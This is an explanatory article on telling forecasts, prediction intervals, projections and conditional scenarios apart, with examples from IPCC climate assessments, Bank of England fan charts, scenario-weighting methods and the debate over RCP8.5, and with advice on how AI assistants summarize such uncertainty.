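# How AI assistants should convey scenario ranges and probabilistic forecasts

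## What forecasts, intervals, projections and scenarios each claim

Most writing about the future consists of forecasts or scenarios. A forecast is a statement of what the writer expects to happen, sometimes with a probability, while a scenario is a description of what would follow if a given set of assumptions held. Climate assessments, central bank reports, energy outlooks and epidemic studies often contain both. Many readers now get these documents through an AI assistant, a chatbot or search tool that uses a large language model to answer questions and summarize documents. A summary can easily overstate the source's certainty by leaving out a scenario's assumptions, which turns it into a forecast, or by reducing a range to its middle value.

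Suppose a planner is writing about how much electricity a town will need at its busiest hour in 2035. The planner could write any of these sentences.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | Peak demand in 2035 will be 120 megawatts. | Demand comes out at another figure; the gap is the size of the error. |
| Prediction interval | There is a 90% chance that peak demand in 2035 will be between 100 and 145 megawatts. | Over many such forecasts, the share of outcomes outside the range is far from 10%. |
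| Scenario | If the planned data centre opens, peak demand in 2035 will be 160 megawatts. | The data centre opens and demand is not 160. |
| Scenario containing an interval | If the planned data centre opens, there is a 90% chance that peak demand in 2035 will be between 140 and 185 megawatts. | Over many such claims whose conditions came true, the share of outcomes outside the range is far from 10%. |

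A point forecast gives a single value as the expected or most likely outcome. Hardly anyone expects it to be exactly right, so readers need to know how far off it usually is. A prediction interval is a range that should contain a future outcome with a stated probability. One outcome outside the range does not show that the interval was wrong. The planner who gave 100 to 145, for example, allowed a one-in-ten chance of that happening. It takes a series of forecasts and their outcomes to tell whether the planner's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events happen.

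The scenario is different because it depends on a set of assumptions, called its condition. If the data centre never opens and demand comes out at 120, that result doesn't test the 160 figure. A newspaper that reported "planners predicted 160 and got it badly wrong" would be blaming them unfairly, because they gave 160 only for the case where the data centre opens.

### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

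People often confuse confidence intervals with prediction intervals, partly because both are labeled "95%". A confidence interval is a range for an estimated quantity, such as an average, calculated by a method that captures the true value at a stated rate over repeated samples. A prediction interval is a range for the next individual outcome.

Take 100 past deliveries with an average time of 50 minutes and a standard deviation (s, a measure of spread) of 10 minutes. If the times are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% ranges are:

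- confidence interval for the average: 50 ± 2 × s/√n, or about 48 to 52 minutes
- prediction interval for the next delivery: 50 ± 2 × s × √(1 + 1/n), or about 30 to 70 minutes

More data shrinks the confidence interval towards zero width. The prediction interval barely changes, because individual deliveries vary however well anyone knows the average. A customer who plans dinner around "48 to 52 minutes, with 95% confidence" has mistaken an estimate of the average delivery time for a prediction about their own order.

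The *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues) of the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, puts warming in 2011–2020 at 1.09°C above the 1850–1900 average, with a 90% interval of 0.95 to 1.20°C. This interval comes from expert assessment as well as statistics, so it is not quite a textbook confidence interval. It applies to the average of a past decade. Natural variability can push any single year about 0.25°C above or below the long-term trend, so a range for one year has to be wider.

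### Projections, baselines and worst cases

A projection is the output of a model run under stated assumptions, and it is a forecast only if its author also expects those assumptions to hold. In the glossary of its 2022 report on mitigation, the IPCC says that projections, unlike predictions, depend on assumptions "that may or may not be realised". It also defines a scenario as a plausible account of how things could unfold if a set of assumptions that fit together holds, and says scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts".

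*Communicating climate futures* (Painter, Marshall and Leitzell, 2024) quotes the climate scientist MacCracken, who defines a prediction as being about an event that is likely whatever the decision maker does, and a projection as being about a possibility that the decision maker could normally influence. Leaving out a projection's condition therefore removes the part that the reader could act on.

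Fields use these terms differently. The Bank of England's *The Inflation Report projections* uses "central projection" for the middle path of what it also calls an explicit forecast. In climate science, a climate projection is a simulated response to a scenario of emissions or concentrations, while an estimate of how the climate will actually evolve is called a climate prediction. The *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms* from the CPUC, California's utilities regulator, repeats these definitions from the IPCC. An assistant that sorts claims by keyword will misclassify some of them.

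A baseline, or reference scenario, is a point of comparison. Modellers compare it with a scenario that adds a policy, and the difference is the policy's estimated effect. The IPCC (2014) calls baselines "counterfactual constructions" that are not meant as predictions. Some baselines assume no climate policy at all, while others include policies already in force or planned. A summary that reports "the baseline" without saying which policies it assumes omits a condition that the results depend on.

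"Business as usual" is an older label for a scenario with no additional policies and with social and economic trends that continue as before. It sounds like a forecast of what will happen if nobody does anything unusual, and the IPCC now uses it less. The best-known example of this confusion is RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario from 2011 that some research papers labelled this way. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, report that one of the field's leading modellers says it was never a likely outcome.

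"Worst case" is also ambiguous. It can mean the most extreme set of assumptions the modellers chose to run, or the bad end of the range of results under one set of assumptions, and the actual outcome could be worse than either.

### Where scenario planning came from

Herman Kahn introduced scenarios to military planning in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, as stories about the future written as if by people living in it. Gaston Berger was developing a similar method in France at about the same time to guide public policy. Pierre Wack began using scenarios for business strategy at Royal Dutch Shell in 1971, and the oil shock two years later upset long-range forecasts and led many other large companies to try them. The purpose was to get managers to prepare for several futures. Probabilities work against that, because people who are told which scenario is likeliest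 tend to plan for it and forget the others. Any single detailed story is also improbable, even if it is useful. And when the outcome depends on the readers' decisions, a probability would amount to a forecast of their own choices. Climate modellers run a handful of scenarios that span a wide range of plausible outcomes because no one knows how the future will unfold, according to Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026). Most scenario authors still do not give probabilities, though some critics think they should.

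### Fan charts

A fan chart shows a forecast as a set of shaded bands that widen over time. The Bank of England made fan charts famous, but its earlier charts, published between February 1993 and February 1996, showed a central path for inflation with a single shaded area around it. The Bank set the edges of that area by adding the average size of its forecast errors over the previous ten years to the central path and subtracting it. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a band of that width contains between 57% and 58% of outcomes, a good deal less than many readers would guess from the picture.

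The Bank of England's later fans are wider. Pearson, the textbook publisher, quotes the Bank on its economics blog as expecting growth to fall within the fan "on 90 out of 100 occasions", which makes the whole fan a 90% prediction interval. Wallis (2020), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, points out that the Bank's preferred central projection, the line down the middle of the fan, is the mode (the single most likely value) and that it underestimates average inflation over a number of years. When the risks lean to one side, the most likely value and the average differ, so "the Bank forecasts 2%" could refer to either.

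Fan charts can also be conditional. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report fan charts* (2017) include one for economic growth "based on constant nominal interest rates at 0.5%". Strictly, its bands apply only if rates stay at that level. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) treats this kind of conditioning as a general feature of central bank forecasting, since inflation depends on interest rates that the bank itself will set. According to the paper, if a bank cannot disclose the path it expects for rates, it is better to let the forecasting model generate one than to assume a path that may be inappropriate.

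When the condition fails, the forecast can miss by a lot. The Bank's August 2021 forecast for inflation in late 2022 was far too low. *Central reservations*, a 2026 speech by Taylor published by the Bank, links the error to changes in the Bank's assumed energy-price path after Russia invaded Ukraine, and to other global factors. So forecasts and scenarios are not perfectly distinct. Most serious forecasts have some conditions in them, but they are still forecasts because the forecasters think those conditions are a fair guess.

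### An interval inside a scenario

The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* shows how projections and intervals can depend on a scenario. It presents five scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. Each label combines a storyline about society (SSP5, for instance, is a fast-growing world that runs on fossil fuels) with the approximate extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. For each scenario, it gives a best estimate of warming above 1850–1900 and a "very likely" range (a probability of at least 90%).

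| Scenario | Emissions | Best estimate, 2021–2040 | Best estimate, 2081–2100 | Very likely range, 2081–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9 | Very low | 1.5°C | 1.4°C | 1.0–1.8°C |
| SSP1-2.6 | Low | 1.5°C | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.4°C |
| SSP2-4.5 | Intermediate | 1.5°C | 2.7°C | 2.1–3.5°C |
| SSP3-7.0 | High | 1.5°C | 3.6°C | 2.8–4.6°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | Very high | 1.6°C | 4.4°C | 3.3–5.7°C |

The bottom row means that if emissions follow SSP5-8.5, warming by 2081–2100 will be about 4.4°C and very likely between 3.3 and 5.7°C. The width of that range reflects scientists' uncertainty about how the climate would respond to those emissions, not how likely the emissions are. The IPCC states that it did not assess "the feasibility or likelihood of individual scenarios".

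In symbols, write T for warming and S for the scenario. The IPCC supplies P(3.3 ≤ T ≤ 5.7 | S), the probability of the range given the scenario, which is about 0.9. To get the plain probability that warming lands in that range, a reader would need

P(3.3 ≤ T ≤ 5.7) = Σ P(3.3 ≤ T ≤ 5.7 | Sᵢ) × P(Sᵢ)

added up over every path that emissions might take. The P(Sᵢ) terms are missing. Someone who gave SSP5-8.5 a 5% chance would put the odds of that scenario happening and warming landing in its range at 4.5%; someone who gave it 50% would say 45%. Both could accept every number in the table. Scenario modellers did in fact judge emissions that high implausible in 2026, and their judgement left the conditional range exactly where it was.

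A scenario range is different again. It is the span from the lowest scenario in a set to the highest. The blog Exploring the Problem Space took the bottom of the lowest range and the top of the highest and wrote that temperatures are "very likely" to rise by between 1.0 and 5.7°C. This would be true if emissions were certain to follow one of the five scenarios, since all five ranges fit inside the span, but the blog omitted that condition, and the IPCC says that its pathways do not cover all possible scenarios. The span of the best estimates, 1.4 to 4.4°C, would not be "very likely" even under that condition, because under SSP5-8.5 the chance of exceeding 4.4°C is roughly even.

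The scenario matters more for projections further into the future. The five scenarios' best estimates for 2021–2040 differ by only 0.1°C, so an assistant that leaves out the scenario omits little information, but a projection for the end of the century loses most of its meaning without it.

### The IPCC's words for likelihood and confidence

"Very likely" in that table has a fixed meaning. The IPCC ties its likelihood terms to probabilities:

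| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | at least 99% |
| Extremely likely | at least 95% |
| Very likely | at least 90% |
| Likely | at least 66% |
| More likely than not | more than 50% |
| About as likely as not | between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | at most 33% |
| Very unlikely | at most 10% |
| Extremely unlikely | at most 5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | at most 1% |

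The categories overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is "likely" as well as "very likely". *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells authors to give probabilities instead of these terms when they have enough information, and not to use "about as likely as not" to mean that they do not know.

Confidence is a separate scale with five steps, from very low to very high. It expresses the degree of trust in a finding, based on the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement behind it (low, medium or high). The guidance explicitly warns against reading it as a probability. When the 2021 summary reports "low confidence in the projected decrease of Antarctic sea ice", it means that the grounds for expecting a decrease are weak, not that a decrease is improbable. An assistant that paraphrases this as "sea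 ice is unlikely to decrease" is reporting a finding that the summary does not contain.

A finding can have both a likelihood and a confidence level. For example, the IPCC gives a very likely range of 2 to 5°C for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, with high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper end. If a finding has a likelihood but no confidence level, readers can assume under the IPCC's guidance that confidence is high or very high.

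Mastrandrea and colleagues also asked IPCC authors to judge and report the certainty of a conditional finding separately from the certainty of what it depends on, and the SSP5-8.5 figure should be reported the same way. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* notes criticism that IPCC authors applied the system inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear. If these experts struggle with the vocabulary, a summarizer should probably keep the original term and put the number beside it.

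### Source uncertainty and model confidence

The uncertainty discussed so far is source uncertainty, which a document expresses about its own claims through ranges, hedges and conditions. Model confidence is the probability a language model assigns to its own answer being correct. Most research on uncertainty in language models covers only model confidence, and it usually checks whether answers given 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time.

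An assistant's confidence in its answer can differ sharply from the certainty of the finding it reports. If a user asks how much warming SSP5-8.5 would bring, the assistant can rightly be almost certain that the IPCC published 4.4°C with a range of 3.3 to 5.7°C. Its answer should still include the range and say that the figure depends on emissions following that scenario. If the user asks instead whether human influence has warmed the planet, the IPCC calls that "unequivocal", but a model with a poor record on climate questions might attach only 60% confidence to its answer. If it then wrote "scientists are unsure", it would be presenting its own doubt as theirs.

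Good calibration does not guarantee a faithful summary. A model could reply "warming will reach 4.4°C by the end of the century" with 95% confidence, and a test with "4.4°C" in its answer key would mark the reply correct. The reply would score very well even though it left out both the range and the scenario.

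## When a set of scenarios can carry probabilities

A set of scenarios gives the chance of an outcome only after someone decides how likely each scenario is. Suppose a forecaster publishes three scenarios for next year's inflation, each a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, centred on 2%, 3% and 6%. Inflation above 5% is almost impossible in the first two scenarios and has a 97.7% chance in the third. The overall chance is about 0.977 times the probability of the 6% scenario, which the three curves don't provide.

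| Weights on the 2%, 3% and 6% scenarios | Chance of inflation above 5% | Average outcome | Chance of landing between 2% and 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 10% | 2.7% | 64% |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 49% | 4.3% | 64% |
| 0, 1, 0 | almost 0% | 3.0% | 98% |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 49% | 4.0% | 50% |

The scenario range is 2% to 6% in every row, but the chance that inflation falls inside it varies from 50% to 98%, so the range can't be read as a prediction interval. (The chance is 64% in both of the top two rows only because the middle scenario has the same weight in each.) The weighted average can mislead too. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, it is 4.3%, yet the chance of inflation between 4% and 5% is only about 2%.

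### How the Scenario Synthesis finds weights

Central banks often publish scenarios and probability distributions side by side without connecting them. In December 2018, for example, a Federal Reserve staff briefing described how a financial recession might unfold but not how likely it was. The same chapter gave a probability distribution for economic growth without describing what might lead to different outcomes. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for linking the two, called the Scenario Synthesis.

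They write each scenario as a conditional density:

pⱼ(y) = p(y | Aⱼ, Mⱼ)

A density is a curve that shows how probability is spread over the possible values of an outcome y, such as growth or inflation. Aⱼ is the scenario's set of assumptions and Mⱼ is the model that turns them into outcomes. Two scenarios can differ because one assumes a higher oil price, or because they rely on different theories of how the economy responds to the same price. The baseline has the same form, with its own assumptions A₀ and model M₀.

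The method then works as follows:

1. Write a density for the baseline and for each scenario. If a scenario is only a single path, Adrian and colleagues slide the baseline's curve along until its centre matches that path.
2. Choose a reference distribution p(y), which is meant to cover every outcome whatever the assumptions. It can come from a survey, a statistical model or expert judgement.
3. Mix the scenario densities using weights αⱼ that are not negative and add up to 1: f(y) = Σ αⱼ pⱼ(y).
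4. Find the weights that make the mixture f as hard as possible to tell apart from the reference p.
5. Check how much of the reference the best mixture still fails to match.

The score for step 4 is ∫ f(y)p(y) / [f(y) + p(y)] dy. This is the chance that someone shown a number drawn from the reference would guess wrong about which of the two curves it came from, if they chose each curve in proportion to its height at that number. The score equals 0.5 if the curves are identical and approaches 0 if they barely overlap, so 0.5 minus the best score measures the remaining mismatch. Adrian and colleagues also add a small penalty that keeps weights away from zero, and they don't let any scenario outweigh the baseline.

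If the reference were the mixture in the top row of the inflation table, with the 2% scenario as the baseline, the method would return weights close to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The method takes its information about likelihood from the reference and divides it among the scenarios.

### When a weight is a probability

The weights add up to 1, but they are usually not the probabilities of the scenarios. Adrian and colleagues identify one special case in which they are. The baseline, the scenarios and the reference must all come from the same model M, and the conditions must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Then

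p(y | M) = Σ p(y | Aⱼ, M) × p(Aⱼ | M)

and each weight is the probability of that scenario's condition, according to the model.

The town planner in the electricity example could meet these requirements with two scenarios, one in which the data centre opens by 2035 and one in which it does not. Adding a third for fast population growth would break the requirements, because the town could grow quickly with or without the data centre. The scenarios also have to imply different outcomes, or the data can't be used to tell them apart. Two of the Federal Reserve's scenarios from December 2007 both had growth of 1.9%, so Adrian and colleagues dropped one.

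That month turned out to be the start of a recession. Adrian and colleagues matched the remaining scenarios to two reference distributions from the time. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York were worried about financial markets, and their distribution implied a 25% chance that the economy would shrink over 2008. A survey of professional forecasters implied 7%.

| Scenario, December 2007 | Growth in 2008 | Weight using New York Fed staff's distribution | Weight using the survey |
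|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.3% | 0.238 | 0.313 |
| Greater housing correction | 0.9% | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Credit crunch | −0.4% | 0.238 | 0.013 |
| Stronger domestic demand | 1.7% | 0.238 | 0.313 |
| More room to grow | 1.9% | 0.238 | 0.313 |
| Greater cost pressure | 1.2% | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Market-based interest rate | 1.6% | 0.027 | 0.031 |

It would be a serious mistake to read this table as a list of probabilities. The credit crunch gets almost a quarter of the weight with one reference and about 1% with the other. The housing correction gets less than 1% with both because its growth figure was so close to the baseline's that it did little to help match the reference, not because anyone had shown that housing trouble was unlikely. Four of the weights are exactly 0.238, which also suggests that the rule against outweighing the baseline limited some of them.

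For December 2018, Adrian and colleagues turn one set of weights into a sample risk statement that assigns "about 7% to a financially driven recession". Many readers would take this as a 7% chance of such a recession. But the 2018 scenarios came from several models, so they fall outside the special case in which weights can be read that way, and the same scenario had a weight of only 0.3% under the Federal Reserve Board's own reference distribution. The weights also depend on which variables are matched. When Adrian and colleagues matched inflation and growth together instead of growth alone, the weight on a foreign slowdown rose from 0.17 to 0.38.

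Brignone, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Making scenarios add up*, found the same sensitivity when they applied the method to the Bank of England's April 2026 scenarios. The most severe scenario received a third of the weight when they matched firms' inflation expectations and two-fifths when they matched market pricing of interest rates.

The method seems more useful for finding gaps in a set of scenarios. In 2007 the mixture differed from the New York Fed staff's distribution mainly at the low end, because the scenarios weren't severe enough. A committee could have learned that without deciding how likely a credit crunch was.

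### Should scenario authors give probabilities?

Climate researchers argued about whether scenarios should carry probabilities long before central banks took up the question. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios, built with six models, and declined to say how likely any of them was. It wrote that people cannot predict systems they understand too poorly. Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, objected that the world has to assess how likely warming is before it can combat it. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied on behalf of the scenario team that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than guess the most likely one.

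van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, set out the arguments that followed. Schneider's side held that policymakers can't weigh risks without probabilities, and that experts can estimate them better than the people who use the scenarios. If the experts decline, users will fill in their own. This soon happened: one prominent study needed probabilities for future temperatures, so it treated the scenarios as equally likely.

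Equal weights aren't neutral, because the probabilities they imply depend on how the authors divided up the possibilities. The IPCC's scenarios had four main storylines, and one of them, a fast-growing globalized world called A1, came in three variants. Treating those variants and the other three storylines as six equally likely scenarios gives A1 a 50% chance. Later work can end up using probabilities even when the authors give none, which is a good reason for authors to say at least which scenarios they find implausible.

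Grubler and Nakicenovic countered that social systems are fundamentally different from natural ones. Schneider answered that scientists often have to estimate probabilities they can't measure for natural systems too. That is a fair answer to the complaint that such probabilities are subjective, but it works less well when people can react to the estimate. If a government passes a carbon tax after hearing that high emissions are 60% likely, its response helps make the estimate wrong. An outside investor might still find the 60% useful, but the government needs to know what would happen with and without the tax.

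A third objection is that a probability can hide how little anyone knows. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) describes climate policy as a case of "deep uncertainty", in which decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the values for ranking the options. The paper warns that experts routinely underestimate uncertainty and that politicians will tend to believe whichever distribution suits their priorities. Asking experts to agree on one distribution could make both problems worse.

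Their alternative is to start with the available policies and look for the conditions under which each fails. Suppose inflation above 5% would cost a company $100 million, and it can insure against the loss for $20 million. If the company cares only about average cost, the insurance is worth buying when the chance of inflation above 5% is more than 20%. With the three scenarios from the start of this section, that means a weight of more than about 0.2 on the 6% scenario. The managers don't have to agree whether the weight is 0.3 or 0.5, because they would buy the insurance either way.

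This greatly reduces the need for probability judgements but doesn't remove it. The managers still have to decide whether the weight is above or below 0.2, and someone has to choose which scenarios to test. Lempert and colleagues admit that their approach is in many respects more subjective than the usual one, but they see an advantage in making people state openly which futures they are leaving themselves exposed to.

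Van Vuuren and colleagues compromised by assigning probabilities within each storyline but not to the storylines themselves. They argue that it is hard to give a meaningful probability for economic growth over a century, but easier within a storyline of rapid globalization. They ran an energy model 750 times with randomly drawn inputs and found that, without climate policy, carbon dioxide emissions over the 21st century could total between 800 and 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon. That range combines uncertainty within the storylines with differences between them, so it has no overall probability.

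The compromise gives readers useful information as long as the condition is stated with the probability. Schneider's *The worst-case scenario* later cited a 5–17% chance of warming above 6.4°C by 2100. That probability holds only under A1FI, the variant of A1 that relies most on fossil fuels.

Economic forecasters also differ on whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. According to Adrian and colleagues, private firms often do so because clients want a single figure. In April 2025, when the Bank of Canada was unsure about US trade policy, it published two scenarios with no probabilities and no baseline, arguing that a baseline would look more precise than it was.

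On balance, the critics have a good case against giving each scenario a single consensus probability, especially when the scenarios span a century. Their case is weaker when the probabilities come with a named source and a stated method, because readers can then compare them with other people's estimates or reject them.

### If every forecast is a "what-if"

Taylor, a member of the committee that sets UK interest rates, argues that every conditional forecast is a "what-if". The Bank of England's central forecast, for example, is conditional on paths for interest rates and energy prices taken from financial markets. On this view, the central forecast and the scenarios come from one distribution of outcomes, and the central forecast describes the part where most of the probability lies.

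This means that a forecast and a scenario differ only in how strongly the author expects the condition to hold. Taylor accepts this much, and describes a scenario as depending on something that forecasters don't strongly expect, or that they consider less likely than the baseline.

A document's label is a poor guide to whether its scenarios can carry probabilities. In May 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, the Bank replaced its forecast with an "illustrative scenario". Taylor points out that it still reflected the committee's best guess, so for most purposes it was a forecast. Conversely, the Bank's regular central forecast may depend on a path for interest rates that the forecasters don't quite believe, because it assumes market rates. Those rates include compensation for risk, so Taylor warns against treating them as a clean prediction of what the Bank will do.

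A conditional forecast can also look much like an unconditional one. *Taking the Highway or the Green Road?* (Phella, Gabriel and Martins, 2025) uses a statistical model of temperature and greenhouse gases to forecast temperatures up to 2050. Under a scenario with high emissions and no climate policy, temperatures followed roughly the same path as in the unconditional forecast. With strong cuts in emissions, they fell below that path after 2040. The match doesn't show that the high-emissions scenario is likely. The model was fitted to data from 1850 to 2023, when emissions mostly rose, so its unconditional forecast is based on something like a continuation of the past.

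Taylor suggests that the Bank add probabilistic guidance to its scenarios, partly because people tend to assume that the middle scenario of three is the central one, even if its authors never meant it that way.

The distinction also affects who is responsible for a miss. Taylor thinks it unfair to blame the Bank for failing to foresee the energy prices that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and compares doing so to marking this week's homework with last week's answers. That defence is reasonable for a forecast that states its energy-price assumption, but not for a prediction interval presented as covering 90% of all outcomes, which should be wide enough to allow for energy shocks. Someone who writes a scenario makes no claim about how likely its condition is, and is responsible only for what they say follows from it.

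### Scoring scenarios afterwards

A conditional projection is difficult to check because its condition rarely comes true exactly. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, give the example of an airline that projects its earnings for 2% and 5% growth in travel. If travel then grows by 3%, the airline has no projection to compare with its actual earnings.

Howerton and Lessler split the gap between a projection and the real outcome into two parts. Model miscalibration is the error that would remain even if the scenario had come true. Scenario deviation is the difference that arises because the world took another path:

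projection − actual outcome = (projection − outcome if the scenario had come true) + (outcome if the scenario had come true − actual outcome)

The two parts of the error can cancel out. Suppose a model projects 1,000 hospital admissions if 50% of people get vaccinated. Only 40% do, and there are 1,000 admissions, so the projection looks perfect. But if vaccination had reached 50%, there would have been only 700 admissions. The model was 300 too high, and the low uptake hid the error. Howerton and Lessler would add the two parts without regard to sign, for a total error of 600. A health department that trusted the model because of this match would underestimate how much good vaccination does.

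The obstacle is that nobody observes the 700. Howerton and Lessler compare three ways around this:

- Score only the scenarios that came close to reality. This is simple, but someone has to decide how close is close enough, and any remaining scenario deviation counts as the model's fault.
- Rerun the model with the conditions that actually occurred, measure its errors in many places, and use the pattern to estimate its errors under the original scenarios. This requires modellers to rerun their work honestly, without using anything they have learned since.
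- Use data from many places to estimate what would have happened under each scenario, then compare the projections with those estimates. This depends on having a good statistical model of the real world.

They tested all three on simulated epidemics in 50 locations, where they could calculate the true answer. The models made projections for 30% and 50% vaccination, and actual coverage fell in between. Scoring only the closest scenario gave biased results. Rerunning the models recovered the full distribution of errors in 14 of 20 comparisons, and estimating the missing outcomes did so in 10 of 20.

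Even so, Howerton and Lessler generally prefer to estimate the missing outcomes. Their simulation assumed that every modeller would rerun the model honestly and exactly, but modellers might not do this when their reputations depend on the result. They make an exception where the projection models capture something that a statistical model would probably miss, such as herd immunity, and they recommend using both methods where possible. Real data would be messier than their simulation, which also tested only single-value projections, not full probability distributions.

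Both of the better methods need many places with different conditions. They work for vaccination in US states, but the world follows only one emissions path. Climate modellers have therefore relied more on other checks, such as whether a model reproduces past conditions and obeys physical laws, although a few studies have tried to score old temperature projections directly.

Scenario designers can avoid some of the difficulty by choosing conditions that someone can measure later, such as the percentage of people vaccinated, and by writing the evaluation plan before the results come in, as Howerton and Lessler advise. Otherwise, a modeller whose projection fails can decide afterwards that a mistaken assumption, such as one about how well the vaccine works, was part of the scenario rather than the model.

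## How the climate scenario RCP8.5 came to be read as a prediction

People have misread the emissions scenario RCP8.5 in two opposite ways. For years, papers and news stories presented it as the future to expect if governments did nothing about climate change. In 2026, scenario researchers judged emissions that high implausible, and President Trump announced that a United Nations projection had turned out wrong. Its developers never offered RCP8.5 as a forecast, though some of the terms they used made it easy to mistake for one.

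### What the authors published in 2011

Climate models take a lot of computing time to run, so modelling centres share a small set of scenarios. *The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011) explains that the researchers who chose the set reviewed 324 published scenarios and settled on four levels of extra heating for 2100: 2.6, 4.5, 6 and 8.5 watts per square metre. They wanted an even number so that no scenario would be in the middle.

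RCP8.5 was the highest of the four pathways. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) assumed a large population, slow income growth, modest progress in technology and energy efficiency, and no climate policy. For this scenario, the IPCC's 2013 assessment projected about 4.3°C of warming by 2081–2100, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4°C.

RCP8.5, which Riahi and colleagues called a "baseline", was high even among scenarios without climate policy. Its heating was near the 90th percentile of those in the literature, and most of the others had emissions closer to those of RCP6, so leaving out climate policy was not enough to produce RCP8.5. The percentile is a rank among published model runs. Modellers don't pick their runs at random from all possible futures, so the rank did not mean there was a 10% chance of something worse.

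Van Vuuren and colleagues warned in 2011 that readers should not interpret the pathways "as forecasts or absolute bounds", and they attached no likelihood to any of them. They also warned against treating the gap between two pathways as the effect of climate policy, because four teams had built the pathways with different models. Researchers ignore that warning when they subtract the damage under RCP4.5 from the damage under RCP8.5 and call the result the benefit of climate policy.

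### "Business as usual"

Many readers came across RCP8.5 as the "business-as-usual" scenario, a label that framed it as the outcome to expect under current conditions. In January 2020 E&E News reported in *Worst climate scenario probably won't happen, scientists say* that climate studies often used this label. The blog Legal Planet wrote in *How Hot Will Things Get?* (2020) that this was what people "customarily called" the scenario. Inside Climate News went further in *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought*, saying that RCP8.5 "was meant to" show policymakers a business-as-usual world. All three articles covered criticism of the scenario or its label.

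The label reduced a list of assumptions to one, the absence of climate policy.

Reading RCP8.5 as a prediction was an easier mistake to make in 2011 than it seems now. Global carbon dioxide emissions had grown by 30% over the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50%, and emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s. This match was weak evidence about 2100, because all four pathways started from the same recent emissions and took time to separate. McSweeney and colleagues report that emissions have been closer to RCP4.5 over the past decade.

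Critics first questioned RCP8.5's assumptions about coal. In 2017 Ritchie and Dowlatabadi argued that the scenario needed a five-fold increase in global coal use by the end of the century, which they called "exceptionally unlikely". In January 2020 the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and the climate policy expert Glen Peters argued in the journal *Nature* that it was misleading to present RCP8.5 as "business as usual". E&E News reported that one of their worries was that an unreasonably bleak scenario could make the Paris Agreement's goals look harder to reach than they are.

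Some climate scientists were unimpressed. Mann (2020) pointed out in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* that a newspaper opinion piece dismissing the need for rapid emission cuts had relied heavily on an earlier article in which Hausfather made a similar case. In *BAU wow wow*, Gavin Schmidt (2020) did not object to dropping the term "business as usual" but found the idea "just not very substantive". The name probably mattered more than Schmidt thought, since much of the argument in 2026 was about what kind of claim RCP8.5 had been.

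### The 2026 scenarios

In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out seven new climate scenarios, the next standard set, in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They judged that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, had become implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emission trends. They also found many of the lowest-emission paths out of date because actual emissions in the 2020s were not following them.

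| Scenario | Condition |
|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy, and emissions are as high as the authors find plausible |
| High-to-Low | Emissions roughly follow High until the second half of the century, then fall rapidly to net zero carbon dioxide by 2100 |
| Medium | Climate policies stay as they were in 2025 |
| Medium-to-Low | Emissions follow Medium until 2040, then fall gradually to net zero carbon dioxide in 2100 |
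| Low | Emissions fall fast enough that warming is likely to stay below 2°C |
| Very Low | Emissions fall fast enough to limit warming to 1.5°C in 2100, after going over it by as little as plausible |
| Low-to-Negative | Rapid cuts start later than in Very Low, so warming goes further over 1.5°C before returning to it |

McSweeney and colleagues put warming under High at about 3.3°C in 2100, with a range of 2.5 to 4.4°C. The top of that range equals the best estimate for the old SSP5-8.5 late in the century. The researchers ruled out a level of emissions, but the warming associated with it could still happen if the climate turns out to be unusually sensitive. The modelling consortium IAMC likewise notes in *Scenarios for CMIP7* that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100. Even in the lowest scenario, warming now peaks at about 1.7°C.

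"Implausible" has a loose meaning here. Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood and call plausibility a subjective judgement. They decline to give probabilities, though they expect High and Very Low to be less likely than the scenarios between them. They also say that High is not "business-as-usual" and that Medium should not be considered the "most likely" scenario.

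The warning about Medium was hard to follow. In May, van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that the world was "now on a trajectory to 2.5-3C of warming", and told FactCheck.org that the world was approximately following Medium. His judgement may well be sound, but it is much closer to a forecast than anything in the paper, and readers will naturally take Medium as the expected future.

### The retirement as a failed prediction

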